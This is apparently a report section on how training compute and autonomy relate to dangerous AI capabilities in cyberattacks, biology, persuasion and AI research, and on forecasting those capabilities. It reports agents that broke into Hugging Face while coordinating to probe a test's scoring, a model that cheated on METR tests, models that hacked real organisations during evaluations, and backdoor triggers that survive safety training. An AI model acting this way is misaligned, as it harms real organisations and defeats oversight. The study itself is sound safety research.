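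AISI also tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack. In a simulated company network called The Last Ones, the model has to find and steal data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

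A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

In an attack this long, small gains in reliability have a large effect. If the steps were independent and equally likely to succeed, raising the success rate per step from about 96.3% to 98.4% would double the success rate of the whole attack, from 3 in 10 attempts to 6 in 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure these rates precisely, and real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. Still, the calculation helps explain how a complete attack can go from impossible to fairly common in a short time.

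The simulated networks are easier targets than many real ones. The model starts with network access, nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI therefore doesn't claim that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Training compute is less informative here. No compute figure has been published for Mythos Preview, so outsiders can't check whether its results were unusual for the amount of compute used to train it. It also improved between its two versions without a new model release. Results also depend on the computing budget for each attempt. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on the simulated networks, 40 times its limit for the horizon tests, and expected further improvement with a larger budget.

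Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cyber benchmarks in a separate index. On this index, the version of Mythos Preview released in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. An earlier version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, so people who looked at different versions could reach opposite conclusions about the model.

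Even within this field, the index mostly measures exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. An attacker also has to find the flaw, and the evidence that models have jumped ahead at this is less clear. After Anthropic gave companies access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious flaws that 21 major organisations recorded rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar spending.

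The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, had already used several AI tools before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The security company AISLE claims that small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. But if small models can do much of this work, attackers and defenders can run many of them in parallel, and a limit on training compute would not cover those models.

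### Biology

Models' scores on biology tests have risen quickly, but it is harder to find out whether a model helps a person do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question. In the experiment, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters that normally screen requests turned off.

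The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. More of the people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

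The models may still have helped, because a trial with only nine complete successes would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues later combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They hadn't planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, it makes a very large effect unlikely for those models and users.

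Models of the same generation helped much more with tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices tasks from eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also did better than experts without them on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

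The two results are consistent if laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. The models gave participants in the laboratory trial useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them the wrong genetic sequences or materials for another task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Benchmark scores therefore overstate how much a model improves a novice's chances of succeeding in the laboratory.

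The laboratory result may also understate how much the same models could help more skilled users. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models. People could become more dangerous as they learn to use existing models, even if training compute and the models' autonomy stay the same.

Other results suggest a larger effect. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI found non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus when they had access to AI. Writing a plan is only part of the work, but AISI tested the plans in a laboratory, so this is stronger evidence than a multiple-choice score.

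Developers have also become more worried. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged the model to be below the company's threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its assessment concerns skilled groups, while the laboratory trial studied novices. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so how much the practical effect has grown is unknown.

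Compute is a reasonable guide to how much biology a model knows, unless the developer has filtered the training data. Autonomy is less relevant to biological risk, because a person does the laboratory work and the model only has to give good advice. It would matter more if a model were designing sequences or running laboratory equipment by itself.

### Persuasion

Researchers have measured the effect of training compute on persuasion unusually well. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults who discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A tenfold increase in effective compute raised the persuasive effect by 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The increase was similar, at 1.83 points, among models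 that the researchers had post-trained in the same way.

The relation between training compute and persuasion almost disappeared among models that companies had post-trained with their own methods. The estimate was 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Grok-3 moved opinions by 9.1 points and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o by 11.8, although Grok-3 had about 12 times the estimated training compute. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart when compared directly. A developer would need about 160 times as much compute to produce the same difference at a rate of 1.59 points per tenfold increase.

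The researchers also built a reward model that predicted how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9. The model was then at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, although it had about a fiftieth of GPT-4o's estimated training compute. Across the experiments, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to be persuasive did.

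Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. The effective methods worked mainly by getting the model to make more claims of fact, and they also made its claims less accurate. A regulator who looked only at training compute would therefore miss the changes that made models most persuasive and the effect of those changes on accuracy.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skilled human persuaders could match newer models. The participants were 56 leading debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with examples of what the AI would have said narrowed the gap but did not close it.

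The models' main advantage seems to be speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made a model write at human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests that the models' advantage comes from fitting more information into a conversation, rather than from choosing better arguments than experts do. Neither a compute figure nor a time horizon measures that advantage.

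Text conversations with paid participants are easier to study than real campaigns, where people can ignore a message or hear from the other side. But some of the persuasive effect lasts, and it can change behaviour. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

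These conversations needed very little autonomy. In the debating experiment, the median conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes, and the model only had to reply to messages. An operator could run thousands of these conversations at once, so a persuasive model could reach a very large number of people even if it couldn't complete a long task alone.

### AI research

The ability to do AI research is a concern because it could speed up the development of every other capability. It would also make training compute a less stable indicator by speeding up gains in algorithmic efficiency.

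Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at less than 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure needs an independent check. If the index measures shares of working time and the rest of the work stayed the same, the whole process would become at most about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)), even if Claude's share took no time. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people still have to check the results.

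Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they fit METR's finding that models designed no useful evaluations even as their scores on checkable tasks rose. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

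Time horizons are more relevant to AI research than to biology or persuasion, because research projects are long and much of the work is programming. They still overstate practical ability, because automated scoring can't easily test whether a research question is worth asking or whether an experiment answers it. OpenAI's data on its own research tasks showed much shorter horizons than METR's tests did. Even so, METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which suggests a large practical effect.

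The same change in an indicator can therefore mean quite different things in the four fields:

| Field | What training compute indicates | What autonomy indicates | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Knowledge, at least in models up to 2024; little about recent jumps | The pace of progress, and increasingly the ability to complete a whole attack | Good for undefended test networks, weak for defended ones |
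| Biology | Knowledge, unless the developer filtered the data | Little about the value of advice to a person | Good for tasks on screen, limited for laboratory work |
| Persuasion | A modest gain, which post-training can easily outweigh | Almost nothing, because conversations are short | Good for text conversations, weaker for real campaigns |
| AI research | An indirect guide through general capability | Whether a model can finish long technical tasks, but not whether the research is good | Mostly company data and small case studies |

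A low autonomy score does not prove that a model is safe. A model that can't finish an hour-long programming task might still give a skilled biologist the one piece of advice they lack, or persuade large numbers of people in short conversations. In both cases, a person supplies the long-term plan. Autonomy tests are most informative about harms in which the model replaces that person.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez, 2025) proposes combining capability thresholds with safety benchmarks for particular risks. To save money, regulators would require the most expensive tests only for models that exceed a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. This would work fairly well for dangers that grow with general capability. But the small Llama model would probably fall below any general threshold, even though it was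 as persuasive as a leading model of its time. A separate threshold for each field would be safer, but somebody would first have to run cheap tests in every field.

### What a model tends to do

Whether a model uses a dangerous capability without being asked depends on its propensities. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

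A capability test could have shown that something like the attack was possible, but not that hundreds of agents would attack a real company while trying to understand a test. GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent cheating in METR's tests was a similar problem, because a time horizon measures whether a model can finish a task, not which rules it will break to do so.

Other cases are harder to interpret. Anthropic has run cyber evaluations since February 2025, starting with 40 self-contained hacking challenges. In July 2026, it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during evaluations that testers had set up incorrectly, the Anadolu Agency reported. Such an incident is clear evidence of capability but weaker evidence of a tendency to exceed instructions, because a model instructed to attack a target may have no information showing that the target is real.

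Whether harmful tendencies grow with scale depends on the tendency. Ren and colleagues found that more capable chat models were more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. The correlation between capability and resistance to sycophancy was −0.73. In a test using text-based games, more capable models sought power less, with a moderate correlation of 0.46. For most kinds of direct harmful request, a chat model's capability was only weakly related to whether it refused.

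*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collected similar findings from other studies. In one series of models that process images, going from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters raised the rate of a kind of sycophancy from 72% to 95%, but cut how often the models relied on a misleading shortcut in the wording from 27.5% to 4.7%. Most of the studies compared only two to five model sizes, so their trends might not continue at the frontier.

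Canale also asks how much harder it becomes to correct a tendency as models grow. For each tendency r, he models the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target as

B = a × N^α

where N is the size of the model or another measure of its capability, and a and α are constants for that tendency. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model does, so it takes up a shrinking share of a budget that grows with model size. If α is above 1, it takes up a growing share.

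He tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and measured the compute needed to correct each tendency. The last column shows what his exponents imply for the largest model, which is 144 times the size of the smallest.

| What the training had to correct | Exponent α | Compute needed, relative to the smallest model |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.8 times |
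| Risky preferences that the model states | 0.48 | 11 times |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 83 times |

All three exponents are below 1, but the sycophancy result was too uncertain to classify. The other two exponents rose towards 1 among the larger models, so a trend fitted to small models could be too optimistic.

Canale also tested hidden behaviour by training models to misbehave only when a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. He could remove the behaviour with no more than 256 training examples when he knew the trigger, but otherwise it survived ordinary safety training at four of the five model sizes. This is a serious problem for measuring propensity, because a test that doesn't include the trigger would miss the behaviour.

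These are early results from a single author, Canale, who used simple questions with two possible answers and makes no claim about frontier models. They are still evidence against using training compute to measure how well-behaved a model is, since larger models can be better in one respect and worse in another.

Permitted autonomy affects this kind of risk more directly, by giving a rare tendency more opportunities to appear. Suppose each action an agent takes has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding its instructions. The chance of at least one violation is about 1% over 100 actions and 63% over 10,000. If 1,200 agents each take 100 actions, at least one violation is almost certain. The Hugging Face agents were not independent, because they could communicate, so one agent's violation could lead others to join in. Testing one agent at a time would miss that risk, however long the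 agent's time horizon.

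## Can a dangerous capability be predicted before a model is trained?

Before a large training run, a developer knows roughly how much compute the run will use but not what the model will be able to do. Predicting a dangerous capability from compute requires three inferences: from compute to loss, from loss to benchmark scores, and from benchmark scores to what people could do with the model in practice. Researchers can predict loss well, and benchmark scores fairly well under some conditions. Nobody seems to have published a method that reliably predicts a specific dangerous capability from the inputs to training.

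### Where the errors come in

Loss is the easiest measure of a model to predict. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's internal code by fitting a power law to the losses of smaller models. Such a fit holds only while the developer trains in the same way. New data or a new model design changes the constants in the formula, and reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's answers without lowering its loss on ordinary text.

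Anyone forecasting years ahead must also assume a rate of efficiency gain. If efficiency could grow anywhere from 3-fold to 10-fold a year, the effective compute of a given run two years from now is uncertain by a factor of 11. Based on the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated, an 11-fold increase in effective compute would raise an MMLU-Pro score from 50% to about 70%.

Predicting a benchmark score from loss adds more error. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey et al., 2026) points out that a lower loss does not reliably bring better performance on a task. Small models also score close to zero on hard tests, so their scores show no trend to extrapolate. A score of zero doesn't show whether success would take ten times as much compute or ten thousand times.

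Whether a high score leads to harm depends on people and circumstances as well as on the model. In the laboratory trial with novices, models that scored well on biology tests did not clearly increase the number of people who completed the central tasks. Even a perfect forecast of the models' test scores would not have predicted that result.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The idea that some scores cannot be predicted from smaller models became prominent in 2022. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, define an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several powers of ten of training compute, then well above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose in the same way, but at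 10²³ FLOP, five times as much compute. Wei and colleagues warn that the compute at which an ability appears is not fixed, because better data, for example, could lower it.

When test scores stay flat as training compute grows, people can misread the reason. In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better than guessing when given one solved example. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be responsible, and proposed trying a different kind of model at a similar size. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, later scored above chance without those changes.

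According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage created by the scoring. Many tests give no credit for an almost correct answer. When researchers instead measure the probability the model assigns to the correct tokens, performance improves smoothly and predictably.

Suppose a task has 50 steps, all of which must be correct, and the model's errors are independent. With 90% accuracy per step, the model completes the task about 0.5% of the time (0.90⁵⁰). With 99% accuracy it succeeds 61% of the time, and with 99.9% it succeeds 95% of the time. The improvement from 90% to 99% therefore looks steady to a tester who marks every step but abrupt to one who counts only finished tasks.

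Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. On six of their tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling in small models whose scores had not yet improved. But they also found jumps on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer. Harsh scoring could still partly explain these jumps, because a model's probability for the right option can rise steadily without affecting its score until that option overtakes the others.

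For at least one task, the jump seems to be real and not a result of the scoring. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a Transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. This kind of jump is less worrying for a forecaster because the developer chooses the number of layers in advance. Someone who had worked out the minimum for a task could predict which models would fail.

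Smooth underlying progress does not remove the practical problem, because harm usually depends on completing the whole task. A burglar who opens nine of a vault's ten locks still can't get in. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail test but rises smoothly on a finer one. For someone trying to prevent an attack, the pass-or-fail result is the one that matters, whether or not the ability is called emergent.

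The finer measure is useful as a warning if testers can divide a dangerous task into steps and score each one. AISI does this with its simulated company network, where Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps before any model had completed the whole attack. But forecasting success on the whole task requires a very precise forecast of step accuracy. In the 50-step example, forecasting 99% accuracy per step instead of 98% would raise the forecast of success from 36% to 61%.

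Testers can also miss a success that is already possible. A model with a 0.5% chance of completing the task would probably fail all 20 attempts in a test, while an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that benchmarks can contain many problems with success rates too low to detect in a normal number of attempts. They estimate how common such problems are from the spread of success rates across the benchmark. On artificial data, this method cut the error in forecasting the gains from repeated attempts by about a factor of ten. It does not predict which of the unsolved problems the model will solve first.

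### Predicting a large model from its smaller relatives

OpenAI made the best-known prediction of a benchmark score from smaller models. Before GPT-4 finished training, the company recorded a forecast of the model's performance on HumanEval, a programming test. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. A power law fitted to the smaller models' results predicted GPT-4's result on the third-easiest group very accurately.

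This is strong evidence because OpenAI committed to its prediction in advance. But the method needs problems that several smaller models can sometimes solve, which is why the 15 hardest were left out. It therefore couldn't predict a dangerous capability that no model has yet shown. The same report also describes a result that simple extrapolation would have missed. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet as a good or bad decision regardless of how it turned out, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

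A forecast's reliability also depends on how close the small models are to the large one in training compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports a backtest, in which researchers use only part of the data to predict a result they already know. The target was Pythia-12B, trained with about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP. Forecasts of its success rate were useful when they included models trained with at least about a hundredth of its compute, but became unreliable when they used only smaller ones. If the same limit applied at the frontier, a developer planning a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need results from models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the EU's threshold.

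Van Adrichem and colleagues have found a way to extend this range. They give weak models varying amounts of help, so that even a model that would normally score zero produces some correct answers. One method puts a worked solution into the prompt and hides some of its words. Another shows only the beginning of the solution. In a third, a stronger "teacher" model influences the choice of each token. The researchers then fit one formula to all the results. Without the terms for a minimum and a maximum score, it is

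score = σ(β₁ × log₁₀C + β₂ × H + β₃)

C is training compute, H is the amount of help, σ is the S-shaped function used in the capability index, and the β values are fitted constants. Help and compute enter the formula in the same way, so more of one can make up for less of the other. Suppose showing a model another 20% of the solution raises its score as much as ten times the compute does. If a model scores 30% after seeing 40% of the solution, a successor trained with 100 times the compute should score about 30% with no help.

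Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on Delphi, a series of open-weight models built for studying scaling. Using a teacher model and only the Delphi models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted how a model trained with a thousand times as much compute would score on GSM8k, a test of school arithmetic. The forecast was within three percentage points of the actual score of 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and including models trained with up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points.

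The researchers also used the two methods that need no teacher to forecast scores for four families of released models on harder tests. The median error, including Delphi, was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for the ordinary method. Part of this difference comes from cases where the ordinary method was far off. For example, it used the two smallest Qwen2.5 models to predict that the 32-billion-parameter version would score close to 100% on a mathematics competition. The real score was 12%, and the forecast that used hints was off by 3 points.

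This is a considerable improvement, but the Delphi result depended on training several copies of the small models with different random starting values. With only one copy at most sizes, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The method also needs a correct solution to every problem. AISI could supply one for a simulated network that it built, but there is no solution to supply for an attack that nobody has devised yet.

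Van Adrichem and colleagues did not try the method on safety tests, but they suggest that testers could extend it to agents by replaying part of a successful run and letting the model continue from there. Needing fewer attempts would save money, since they put the cost of a single attempt at AISI's network simulation at $3,000 to $5,000 for a frontier model. On their own tests, one attempt per problem with hints ranked very similar models about as accurately as five attempts without hints.

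### Predicting one ability from others

Forecasters who have no series of small models from the same developer can use models from many developers instead. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on ordinary benchmarks. Three principal components captured about 97% of the variation, so they could describe each model with three numbers, S. They then assumed two relations:

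S = θ × log C + ν

log-odds of success on a new task = β × S + α

The constants θ and ν differ between model families, because some developers get more from their compute than others. The constants β and α depend only on the task, so they are the same for every family. A researcher can therefore fit the second equation to models from all developers together, without knowing how much compute any of them used.

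The researchers tried this on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They fitted the curve to weaker models, many of which did poorly on the tasks, and predicted the scores of stronger ones. With data from dozens of models instead of the usual handful, the apparent jumps were steep but smooth curves. Predictions from the three numbers were much more accurate than those from training compute. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024. That September, they checked the formulas against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions held up well.

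They had similar success using only weaker models to predict GPT-4's overall scores on two collections of agent tasks. Programming ability was one of the most important predictors. There is less evidence for this than for the emergent tasks, because they checked the predictions against only GPT-4 and Claude 2 for one collection and only GPT-4 for the other.

These predictions start from benchmark scores, which do not exist until the model is trained. A tester can use them to predict what a finished model will probably do on an expensive test, but not what a planned model will do. Forecasting from compute also requires the first equation, with constants taken from earlier models in the same family. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, object that this would underestimate future models, because those constants leave out later improvements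 in method.

Kearns (2025) disputes what the three numbers measure. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, he argues that the main component is largely a stand-in for model size and that the method overfits the benchmarks it starts from. His alternative separates size from ability and allows for errors in the tests, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately. The first criticism seems too strong, because a mere stand-in for size could not predict so much better than size itself, as it did in Ruan and colleagues' tests. The second is more serious for predicting dangerous capabilities, because a test of one may be quite unlike the benchmarks the method starts from.

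Average performance across many tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which David Owen found that compute could predict overall performance on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, but not performance on individual tasks. Errors in predicting different tasks partly cancel out in an average. Dangerous capabilities are individual tasks or small groups of them, so predictions of them don't benefit from this averaging.

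### How did the forecasts for 2026 turn out?

Pimpale and colleagues wanted to forecast the best score that any model would reach by a given date. They compared six methods on 38 existing models, fitting each method to older models and using it to predict the scores of newer ones. The table shows the typical error for the best models of each period, in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
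|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo, a rating based on users' votes between answers | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component of other benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two most accurate forecasting methods used release date and ignored training compute. Release date reflects both larger training runs and better methods, while compute reflects only the size of the runs. Release date had this advantage for frontier models, but when Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models, including small ones, compute did better. The test periods were also short, some only two months, so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts made a year or more ahead would be.

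For the agent tests, they used release date and Elo, because the compute of most frontier models was secret. Their forecasts for January 2026 depended on how much effort developers put into elicitation:

| Test | Simple agent software | Best available software |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real programs) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, with 1 as the expert level) | 0.73 | no forecast |

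On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast date for a model to reach 90% ranged from March 2026 to January 2028, depending on the software used to run the model. At the time of the forecast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the researchers' simple software and 62% with the best public system. Even a forecaster who knew exactly what future models would be like could therefore have been wrong by almost two years if they misjudged the software.

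Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the start of 2026, scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Anthropic. The forecast of 87% was about six points too high. That is a good result for a forecast made a year earlier, and well within the stated uncertainty, since the 95% interval for reaching 90% ran from October 2025 to September 2027. The overestimate is surprising, though, because Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecast to be too low, as it left out the gains from reasoning models.

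A fault in the test may explain it. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the test's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those had faulty grading that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test, so even a perfect programmer might have scored only about 84% without luck or prior knowledge of the answers. The forecasting formula assumed that scores could rise to 100%, so it made no allowance for these faults.

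Human forecasters have made larger errors in the other direction. A Forecasting Research Institute panel forecast a score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, but models reached 33%. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Ajeya Cotra's forecast of time horizons looked much too conservative within two months. These cases involve different tests and periods, so they can't show that fitted curves predict better than experts. But they do suggest that a panel's doubts about rapid progress are weak evidence that a capability is far away.

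### Forecasting rare behaviour in a finished model

A developer may test a trained model on a few thousand prompts before release, while users send billions, so a behaviour too rare to appear in testing could appear every day in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how rare such a behaviour is by measuring, for each test prompt, the probability p that the model responds in the unwanted way, even if it never does so in the test. They found that as the number of prompts grows, −ln p for the prompts with the highest p falls roughly as a power law.

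In an invented example, the worst prompt in a typical hundred has a one-in-a-million chance of producing harmful instructions, and the worst in a thousand has a chance of 1 in 10,000. Between these two, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the forecast is:

| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Chance of a harmful answer |
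|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

The last two rows are predictions from a test of 1,000 prompts. Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000 in tests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings for this kind of misuse, 72% were. Only 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error because it gives false reassurance. The method was less helpful for choosing which of two models would find the most harmful prompts on a fixed budget. It picked the right one 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more frequent winner.

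The largest deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, far short of the billions of prompts that popular models receive. The method also assumes that future prompts resemble the ones in the test, which would not hold if an attacker studied the model and changed tactics. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that the method needs access to the distribution of prompts after release. Above all, the method forecasts what a trained model will do when more people use it, so developers can't use it to predict the dangers of their next model before training starts.

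### Could anyone have predicted Claude Mythos Preview?

Forecasts have worked best when they predicted averages over many tasks, for models not too far beyond those already tested, and when the training method stayed the same. The first complete network attack by a model fit none of these conditions well. It was a single task that every earlier model had failed, and developers were changing their post-training quickly at the time.

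Nobody seems to have publicly forecast Mythos Preview's cyber ability from its training inputs. Outsiders could hardly have done so, since Anthropic has not published the model's compute or described its data in detail. Forecasters who extended the trend in cyber scores would have expected less progress, since the model was well ahead of both Epoch AI's and AISI's trends.

Anthropic says that it did not train Mythos Preview specifically for its cyber abilities, and that they came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. If so, someone could perhaps have predicted much of its cyber ability from its scores on ordinary programming tests, as Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's agent scores. They would still have needed the finished model to run those tests. Training inputs would also be less informative about a developer's intentions, because a regulator who looked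 for hacking material in the training plan might have found nothing unusual.

Developers are much better placed than outsiders to predict a dangerous capability. They know their training method and usually train smaller models before a large run, so they could test those models on dangerous tasks, with hints where necessary, and record a forecast before the run begins. OpenAI made a similar forecast for GPT-4, but it covered ordinary programming problems, and the company says only that it recorded the forecast before training ended. A regulator could assess a forecast made before training while there is still no model to examine. After several training runs, the regulator could also compare the developer's forecasts with the results to see how accurate they were.

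## How well does a compute threshold pick out the models that need scrutiny?

Like a medical screening test, a compute threshold is an easy first check that picks out a small group for closer examination. It can flag a model that doesn't need scrutiny (a false alarm) or fail to flag one that does (a miss).

A miss can do more harm than a false alarm. After a false alarm, a developer has paid for tests and paperwork that reveal nothing, and a regulator has spent time reading them. After a miss, nobody may look for a dangerous capability until people are already using the model, and if the developer has published the parameters, it cannot take them back. *The Closing Window* puts the top open-weight models at around a terabyte, small enough to copy easily, and estimates that a model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Regulators therefore have good reason to accept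 many false alarms to avoid one miss.

Which models a threshold misclassifies depends on the purpose of the rule. The AI Act compares models with the most advanced ones, so an old model can become a false alarm when better models come out. It may still need scrutiny for a particular dangerous capability, because it still has that capability.

### False alarms above 10²⁵ FLOP

Some of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list are no longer near the frontier. Inflection AI released Inflection-2 in November 2023 and reported its training compute as 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, right at the EU's threshold. Epoch AI used it as one example of a weaker model at that scale when searching for other models to list. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, released in June 2024, was trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Both models came out before the first reasoning models and are far behind the leading models of 2026. If a developer released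 an equally capable model today, trained with slightly more compute than Inflection-2, the AI Act would still presume that it had high-impact capabilities.

This is only a presumption, though. The Act lets a developer argue that its model's specific characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk, even though it exceeds the threshold. If the Commission agrees, the false alarm will have required only a notification and a written argument from the developer.

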